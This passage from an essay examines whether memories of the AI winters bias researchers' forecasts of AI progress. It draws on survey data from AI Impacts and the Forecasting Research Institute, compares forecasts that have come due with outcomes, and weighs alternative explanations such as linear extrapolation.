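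Σ S(*e*)σ(*e*) / Σ S(*e*).

Suppose someone is judging whether a new technology boom will collapse and has two relevant memories. One is of another technology boom that collapsed. Its similarity to the new boom is 0.8, and when the person recalls it, they can imagine a collapse six times in ten. The other is of a friend's restaurant that closed. Its similarity is 0.4, and when they recall it, they can imagine a collapse only one time in ten. The formula gives a 43% chance of collapse. A second memory like the first would raise this to 50%, but a second memory like the restaurant would lower it to 35%. Although the restaurant is also a memory of failure, it lowers the estimate because it sometimes comes to mind instead of the collapsed boom. The model also allows for people who ignore their memories and report a statistic they have heard.

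The idea came from surveys of 4,525 Americans during the first year of Covid-19. On average, they thought that 8.6% of infected people would die, when scientific estimates were about 0.7%. People who had been in hospital for some other reason in the past year said 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Older people were less pessimistic than the young, even about their own chances, although the disease was far more dangerous for them. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people had many memories of other troubles, which competed with Covid in their minds. They worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so the surveys are weak evidence for it.

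They designed their next study to test the model. In 2023 they asked 3,000 people how likely they were to suffer significantly from a major cyberattack in the next five years. Before answering, three randomly chosen groups had to recall a particular kind of bad experience, if they had had one, while a fourth group received no reminder. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied, for participants who passed a basic numeracy test.

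| Experience | Average similarity to a cyberattack (1 to 7) | Effect of being in the reminder group | Effect of having had the experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity theft or a data breach | 5.95 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| Money troubles | 3.22 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Death of a loved one | 1.95 | +0.06 (could be chance) | +0.03 (could be chance) |

The reminders matter most because they gave people no new information. Someone who has struggled with money already knows it, and the struggle is almost no evidence about cyberattacks. Yet recalling it raised the estimates, and random assignment rules out age, wealth and character as explanations. The last column is less conclusive, since victims of identity theft may really be at greater risk.

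The effect also depended on how similar a person considered the two events. Even the reminder of a death had a clear effect on people who saw an unusually strong resemblance between it and a cyberattack. The memory of an AI winter might therefore strongly influence a researcher who sees today's systems as another round of expert systems, but hardly affect one who sees them as something new, even if both remember it equally well.

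### What a memory effect should look like in AI

These studies suggest how to tell a memory effect from sensible learning. A purely rational forecaster would learn as much from a good history of the winters as from living through them, and would not change a forecast merely because somebody mentioned them. If memory is skewing forecasts, people who lived through the winters should forecast differently from people who have only read about them, and mentioning the winters should change forecasts.

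If personal experience shapes forecasts, researchers who worked through the AI bust of the late 1980s should forecast later dates than their younger colleagues. But age could also explain that difference, and AI has not had the many rises and falls that let Malmendier and Nagel rule it out. A better comparison would be between researchers of the same age in the United States and in South Korea, where funding grew throughout the American slump. Second-hand memories could still make a difference between the two groups harder to detect. Bordalo and colleagues include experiences learned from the media among those people can recall, although Malmendier expects personal experience to matter more.

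Forecasts should also become more cautious when something brings the AI winters to mind. In *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues used a survey run by the Dutch central bank to show that prompting people to recall personal money or health troubles shifted their forecasts of inflation and house prices. In two laboratory experiments, Duncan (2016) found that memories of past events swayed decisions more when people saw a familiar scene than when they saw a new one. A fall in AI companies' share prices might therefore affect the forecasts of AI veterans of the 1980s more than those of newcomers.

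The wording of a question could have a similar effect. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory and Probability* that people overestimate unlikely events that a question brings to mind and neglect those it does not. People could therefore give a high estimate when a survey asks about the chance of another AI winter, but ignore winters when asked for a date for human-level AI.

The effect should weaken with time. If memories of AI faded as fast as memories of the stock market, a single bad year in the late 1980s would now have less than a quarter of its original weight for someone who was 30 at the time. But the slump lasted many years, and its later years have had less time to fade. The chief executives' reaction also suggests that a new shock can revive an old memory.

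### Where AI differs

Most of this evidence concerns repeated events, where people soon learn whether they were right. Investors see a return every year, and chief executives learn their company's profit within months of forecasting it. This may be why the executives' extra pessimism lasted only about three years, although Koo and colleagues think memory may still have slowed their learning. A researcher who forecasts human-level AI for 2060 gets no such feedback. A bias could therefore last much longer in AI forecasts than in company forecasts and would be much harder to detect.

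The cyberattack experiment is closer to the AI case because the participants were judging something that had never happened on that scale. But they were members of the public who answered within minutes of the reminder, and nobody knows the true risk. The experiment shows that recall can change a forecast of a new event, but not whether it makes the forecast worse or whether the change lasts.

These studies cannot be used to estimate how many years a remembered winter would add to a forecast of AI, because share ownership, company profits and the risk of a cyberattack cannot be converted directly into years. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would be small if most answers in a survey fell within a decade of one another, but it could amount to several years if they ranged over a century.

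## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, but researchers can track how those forecasts have changed and compare forecasts of nearer events with what happened. In the past few years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The size of the error varies widely by question, and some forecasts were right or put events too early.

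### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who have published in leading AI journals and conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming that nothing seriously disrupts science. It separately asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

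| Survey | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years away at the time | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The two dates for 2022 come from different analyses of the same survey answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059, and Grace and colleagues later calculated a date of 2060.

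AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. It had invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples. If these researchers share their employers' optimism, the field as a whole expected HLMI sooner than 2042.

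Grace and colleagues calculate a headline date such as 2042 from all the respondents' forecasts, rather than taking it from a typical researcher's answer. Half of the respondents give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplies three points that link a year to a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to each person's points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

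The 2023 survey's headline date for HLMI was 2047. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) got 2073 from the same survey by merging the questions about tasks and occupations and using the median answer instead of the average. To see how the median can change the date, suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. The median is only 40%, so using it gives a later date. Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 probably comes from including the occupations, and Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median is better than the average.

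Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the matching years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to defend. The 2024 survey's dates for the two are 56 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Adamczewski found that the dates for tasks, which are earlier, get far more publicity, so most people have heard only those.

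Researchers also disagree widely with one another. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years, but about one in seven gave 4% or less and about one in seven gave 75% or more. In every survey up to 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

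The survey results depend heavily on wording and method, so they are poor evidence that HLMI will arrive around 2042 rather than 2035 or 2070. They are better evidence of how opinion has changed, because AI Impacts has kept the main questions and the method nearly the same.

### The claim that AI is always 20 years away

Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. This doesn't fit the common joke that experts always place human-level AI about 20 years away, which would have put the date at 2036 in the 2016 survey and 2044 in the 2024 one. Older opinion doesn't fit the joke either, since the median respondent in the 1972 survey said 50 years. The latest survey might seem to confirm the joke if read alone, because its forecast date was 18 years away.

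A forecaster could reasonably say every year that human-level AI is 20 years away. If it had a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year until it came, there would always be a 50% chance of it arriving within the next 20 years. But 70 years have passed since 1956 without human-level AI, and a forecaster who has held this view since then would have given a wait that long only a 9% chance.

The HLMI date moved earlier in every survey after the first, which suggests that researchers kept seeing more progress than they had expected. Unbiased forecasters cannot predict which way they will revise their forecasts, because anyone who knows they will name an earlier date next year should name it now. If anything, uneventful years should make the date later, since each one rules out an early arrival.

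Three revisions in the same direction are still weaker evidence of bias than they look, partly because different people answered each time. About two thirds of the total shift also came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a single surprise could explain most of it. Before ChatGPT, researchers were hardly becoming more optimistic. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved by only a year or two, and the date for occupations moved 28 years further into the future. Researchers in the later surveys also gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016.

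In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power have moved in the same direction as the surveys. They think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but it probably does so only a little, because the people behind all these forecasts were watching the same AI systems improve. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field lacks the forecasts with known outcomes that it would need to learn how far to trust its methods.

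### Forecasts that have come due

Shorter forecasts can supply some of those outcomes. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy, usually on geopolitical questions) through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts by the panel, company leaders and himself with 18 months of results.

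| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (medians of the three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
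| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the furthest off of these. Todd had forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and AI had almost reached that more than three years early. The forecast about work was off by less than two percentage points. But AI was already assisting with about 4% of work hours in November 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's early results. If the two figures measure roughly the same thing, most forecasters expected almost no growth in more than a year.

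METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures task length by finding how long human experts need for a software task and checking whether an AI system can complete it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes how quickly forecasts of this measure went out of date. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system METR had measured could complete tasks that take human experts 1.5 hours 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

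To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, task length would have to double about every seven months. Earlier in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to more than six by the end of the year. The experts were therefore forecasting a marked slowdown, whether or not they realized it. Todd recalls that in early 2025 he similarly often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

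Five misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than one, but they are not independent. A better model tends to score higher in both mathematics and programming, and customers will pay more for it. A year and a half of unusually fast progress would also make almost any moderate forecaster look too cautious. Todd was not neutral either, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His assessment is more credible because he also found his own forecasts too slow, and because the panel answered LEAP's questions before anyone knew the results.

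AI100, a Stanford project, convenes an international panel to assess AI every five years. Smith (2026) writes in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, a summary of the latest report, that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be in 2026. This is the panel's judgement rather than a count of forecasts.

### The mathematics problem forecast for 2054

Researchers made a far larger error about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked them when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, though formal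 validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Researchers gave much the same answer in 2023, when they put this milestone 27 years away, in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. So the surveys don't show that researchers brought this date forward, although they did bring forward the date for HLMI. The two dates in the 2024 survey are also hard to reconcile, because researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042 but to need 12 more years to solve a famous mathematics problem. They may not have counted such problems as tasks that human workers can accomplish, or they may not have compared their answers.

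Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this caliber by December 2027. He expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

The 28-year error on one milestone shows that AI researchers can be badly wrong about AI's near future in a field close to their own. It does not mean that forecasts of human-level AI are also 28 years too late. Mathematicians can state a problem precisely and check a proof, but most work can't be specified or checked that way.

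### Which forecasters came closest

Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the slowest of the groups he compared. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress. Portfolio reports that members of the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of LEAP's forecasts.

The superforecasters had done worse than experts before, in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Both groups forecast AI's scores in mid-2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across the four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. On the Olympiad question alone, the figures were about 9% and 2%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42.

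Since then the superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. On some questions the superforecasters now give earlier dates than the experts. Their median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

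Company leaders, by contrast, predicted progress somewhat too early. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

Their most quoted predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent forecasts, five of which had a result by September 2026. Only one, the Olympiad gold medal, came true on time, and the other four missed. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

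This tally is compatible with Todd's verdict. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a prediction as a miss whether the event came six months late or never. The deadline mattered for a hospital deciding in 2016 whether to train radiologists, or a company deciding in 2025 how many programmers to hire.

The company leaders may also have done well more because of temperament than skill. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will beat more cautious forecasters whenever progress is rapid. The same habit led to the forecasts of 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Company leaders know about their unreleased models, which should help them, but they also gain customers and investors by promising a lot. Eighteen months of results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

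### Forecasts that held or came too early

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far they have been right. Todd, for instance, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". People who badly underestimated AI's capabilities were therefore roughly right about its economic effects, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption lags behind technical capability.

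The forecast was also easy to get right, because large economies rarely change course within 18 months. Forecasts for 2030 will be a harder test. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists, technology workers and professional forecasters considered how AI might affect the United States by that year. In the fastest scenarios, economic growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, and a smaller share of people would be in the labour force.

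Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may prove too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, underestimated revenue even though it described an especially rapid path to superhuman AI. Its figure for the largest AI company in September 2026 was $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, a smaller error than that of most panel forecasts, which underestimated progress.

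### A prominent sceptic's predictions

People who expected AI to disappoint have track records too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the predictions of Ed Zitron, a writer Luu describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". He argued that Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation.

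All three companies kept growing. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion. Over the same two years, revenue at Google's parent company rose from $307 billion to $403 billion, and Microsoft's from $228 billion to $305 billion. In the first half of 2026, the three grew between 18% and 30% from a year earlier.

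Luu looked at the reasoning behind predictions as well as their results, since the result doesn't always show whether the argument was sensible. Zitron based his case against Meta partly on a fall in Facebook's user numbers. He seems to have taken the numbers from an outside tracking firm, and Meta's own figures contain no such sustained decline. Even if Google's search engine had got worse, as Zitron claimed, the company could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business.

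Zitron's prediction failed, but it was about companies rather than AI's capabilities. Meta and Google earn most of their income from advertising, so their healthy revenue does not show that their spending on AI will pay off. One writer also cannot represent sceptics in general. For example, Marcus's complaint that AI systems are unreliable has held up better than his dismissal of Schmidt's forecast. Luu does not habitually defend technological optimism. In a 2022 review of predictions by futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he found that most had been wrong in both their results and reasoning.

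### The forecasts that shortened in November 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward sharply in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's change was the most publicized, but the group had earlier revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025 it lengthened them. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* and put his own forecast at around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 he had moved his even-odds date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

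The November change was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

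Its main new evidence was a METR report published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the work. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, a range in which one year brings between about 16 months and three years of progress at the old rate.

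Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR also depends on Anthropic for access, which worries some critics.

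Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, warned of "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timeline an outlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier, since AI companies had already described how much faster their research was going. If he is right, new information does not explain all of the November shift.

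These forecasters are a small group, and many of them know one another. When LEAP questioned its much broader panel in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming that happens, was 2050. Here AGI means a commercial AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the overall chance of AGI by then is only about 40%, which is half of 80%. The same calculation gives about 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI has an even chance is between those years.

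LEAP's questions about what panellists will agree on have confused people before. The institute had to correct an earlier report that seemed to give a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events.

Forecast dates for AGI are much earlier when the definition is looser. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample was small, and a researcher who says AGI already exists may fully agree with a LEAP expert about what current systems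 can do.

The AI Futures Project's new forecast is unusually easy to check, because it should be clear by January 2028 whether a leading AI company still prefers human researchers. Forecasts that put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2040s or later will take much longer to score.

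## Whether memory of the winters explains the forecasting errors

Most of the recent forecasts of AI's abilities predicted slower progress than occurred, and memories of the AI winters could be the reason. If so, people who lived through a winter should predict later dates for AI than people who did not. Forecasters from outside the field should be more accurate than AI researchers, and researchers from places that had no winter should be more optimistic. Surveys offer some evidence on each of these predictions, although the surveys were not designed to test them.

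### Researchers with long careers

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had spent longer in the field did not differ significantly from newcomers in when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues divided 208 respondents into four groups by time in the field and calculated a combined forecast for each. They did the same with citation counts, a rough measure of seniority, and again found no significant difference.

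This is evidence against an effect of personal memory, but the test was weak. The second winter ended in 1993 by the usual dates, so only respondents with more than 30 years' experience had worked in AI before then. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI. The longest-serving group had 59 people, and Grace and colleagues do not report how many of them started before 1993. If ten did, and memory of the winter led each to give a date ten years later than they otherwise would have, the group's average would move by less than two years. Individual forecasts differ by decades, so that shift would probably not show up in a comparison of groups this small.

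The result is stronger evidence if the slump lasted two decades, as Haigh argues. People who entered the field in the late 1990s would then have lived through part of it too, and the longest-serving group probably includes many of them.

The survey could also have missed the researchers whom the winter affected most. AI Impacts invited only people who had published at leading venues the year before, which left out anyone who had retired or given up on AI in the 1990s. Those who stayed may have been the most hopeful to begin with. Authors with more than 1,000 citations also replied at only 69% of the usual rate.

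Grace and colleagues put anonymized responses online, so other researchers may be able to compare people with more and less than 30 years in the field. Pooling several surveys would work better, because any single survey probably includes very few people who worked in the field in the 1980s.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes a table of answers by seniority, but it covers the danger of AI rather than its timing. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48.0% gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The gap is smaller for respondents who had started their doctorates by 2003, of whom 54.7% gave at least 5%. The table can't show whether senior researchers expect HLMI later, because respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point, and someone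 who expected it in 2100 had no reason to give a lower probability.

Even a much larger survey that found no difference by age would leave collective memory untested.

### Forecasters from outside the field

In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts. Superforecasters had also done worse than experts in the 2022 tournament. Most people in these two groups have no personal memory of losing a grant or a job in an AI winter, so they should have been more accurate than the experts if such memories were the main reason forecasts underestimated progress.

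But experts differ from outsiders in knowledge as well as memory. If an expert's knowledge moved a forecast ten years earlier and memories of a winter moved it five years later, the expert would still give a date five years earlier than an outsider with neither. So the comparison suggests that personal memory did not outweigh the experts' other advantages, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

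Collective memory could have led all the groups to forecast slower progress. A superforecaster who starts by looking up how past predictions of AI turned out will find the winters within minutes. Members of the public may know little about the history of AI, but they have seen other technologies fall short of their publicity.

The superforecasters' later change of mind is harder to explain by memory. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. The largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group, 43%, chose "technology of the century", like electricity. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives before 2100, is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The public's average rating of AI's importance barely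 moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The history of AI did not change in those nine months, but a great deal of new evidence about AI systems appeared. The simplest explanation is that superforecasters had not been following AI closely and then caught up, while most of the public did not. Memory of the winters may have made the superforecasters more cautious at first, but if so, less than a year of evidence overcame most of the effect.

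### Researchers from Asia

The regional evidence fits the memory hypothesis best. A gap in HLMI dates between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America appeared as early as AI Impacts' 2016 survey. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than the date for all other respondents combined, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues.

Suppose the winters explain that whole gap, and researchers educated in Asia were not influenced by them. This group made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. If the other 61% had answered as they did, the survey's date for HLMI would have been about seven years earlier, near 2040 instead of 2047. That would be a large effect, but far smaller than the error of nearly three decades in the forecast for solving a famous mathematics problem.

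There are good reasons to doubt that the winters explain most of the gap. Asia was also exposed to disappointment, since Japan's Fifth Generation project failed and the founders of South Korea's first AI association passed on warnings from the United States. Grace and colleagues also sorted people by where they took their first degree, so someone who studied in Seoul and then took a doctorate in California counts as Asian, despite years of exposure to the American version of events. Most respondents began their careers long after 1993, so any effect of the winters on this gap would have to come mainly from collective memory.

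The groups also differ in what they expect AI to do. Respondents educated in Asia gave a median chance of 15% that HLMI would turn out extremely well, compared with 10% for those educated in North America. When asked directly about human extinction or a similar loss of power, the Asia-educated group gave a median of 10%, compared with 5%. Respondents educated in Asia may expect AI to have larger effects of every kind, for reasons of culture, training or age. But memories of failed hype could produce the same pattern by leading North Americans to expect less of AI in every respect, so these answers fit both explanations.

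A difference between Asia and North America as a whole could have many causes, so separate figures for each country would be more informative. If memory of the winters affects forecasts, Korean researchers should be more optimistic than Japanese researchers of the same age, because Japan had a famous failure and South Korea did not. British researchers should be less optimistic than those in the rest of Europe, because the Lighthill report did the most damage in Britain.

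Researchers' forecasts can also vary with the conference they attend. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. Forecasts can therefore differ significantly between groups of researchers who have all had the chance to learn the same history. The survey does not show that peers influenced these forecasts, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to attend a conference about it.

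The 2023 survey allows another comparison of this kind. Its organizers had previously invited only researchers who published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added four venues, including the conference of AAAI, the society that hosted the 1984 panel on AI winters. If the older AI societies had passed on the memory of the winters, researchers who published only at the new venues might have given later dates. The two groups' dates for HLMI differed by about three months. The test is rough because the new venues also included ICLR, a conference centred on neural networks.

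### The same memories and opposite errors

Predictions made from 2015 to 2019 put the arrival of driverless cars far too early, even though the AI winters were more recent then than they are now. This is evidence against the idea that memories of the 1980s steadily held forecasts back, which would have made them underestimate progress throughout the past decade. Many of those predictions came from journalists and company leaders rather than researchers, so they are a better guide to public expectations than to expert opinion.

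Researchers were not especially timid in those years either. In 2018, the median respondent to a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do could already be automated, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. AI Impacts' respondents in 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Its respondents in 2022 gave the same chance by 2029, so researchers were becoming more cautious about near-term progress shortly before it sped up.

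The memory hypothesis could still hold if the effect comes and goes. A disappointment might revive older memories, as with the chief executives who became more pessimistic after 2008. The failure of driverless cars to arrive on time could have revived memories of the AI winters. But if the effect can appear whenever forecasts are slow and vanish whenever they are fast, the hypothesis is very hard to test. Testing it would require an independent measure of when people were thinking about the winters, such as how often they mentioned them in interviews or when explaining their forecasts.

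### Reading growth as a straight line

Forecasters may simply be projecting exponential growth as a straight line, a mistake Shannon observed in 1963. Todd blames it for some of his own misses. He writes that he did not fully appreciate that when scores grow steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

The difference soon becomes large. Suppose a system's score on a test goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will forecast 12% two years later. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64%, and the forecast will be wrong by 52 points. Doubling can't continue for long after that, because no score can exceed 100%.

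Researchers' forecasts of HLMI in the 2023 survey can be compared with a straight-line projection of past progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Someone who had seen an area cover 20% of the distance in five years would project another 20 years at the same pace. The median of these projections was 19 years. When asked directly about HLMI, respondents gave a combined forecast of 24 years.

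Respondents forecast slower progress than a linear extrapolation would give, although 60% thought their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it and only 17% thought it had slowed down. Linear extrapolation alone can't explain these forecasts. Memory of the winters might, but so might the definition of HLMI. It requires machines to master every task, so the date depends on the slowest area, and a researcher could sensibly expect some other area to take longer than their own.

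### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

Todd also blames his early misses on choosing figures halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. This can be sensible, because unusually fast growth is often partly luck and tends to slow down. For example, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 3.3 times in a year if it doubled every seven months, and eight times if it doubled every four. A forecaster who finds the two equally plausible might predict growth of about five times. That forecast will be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if it ends, so a single forecast that turns out too low is not evidence of bias.

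Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. For example, he predicted that AI would complete six-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected about three hours. He improved without having to forget the winters. But he is one person explaining his own errors in hindsight, and people don't always know why they made a judgement.

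The belief that trends generally return to normal is also hard to separate from memory of the winters, because someone who remembers two failed booms has a reason to expect a third to slow down. The two causes would lead to different forecasts after a slow period, however. A forecaster with that belief will expect progress to speed up again. Someone whose caution comes from the winters has no such reason to raise a forecast, and may take the slow period as a sign that another winter has begun.

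### The wording of the question

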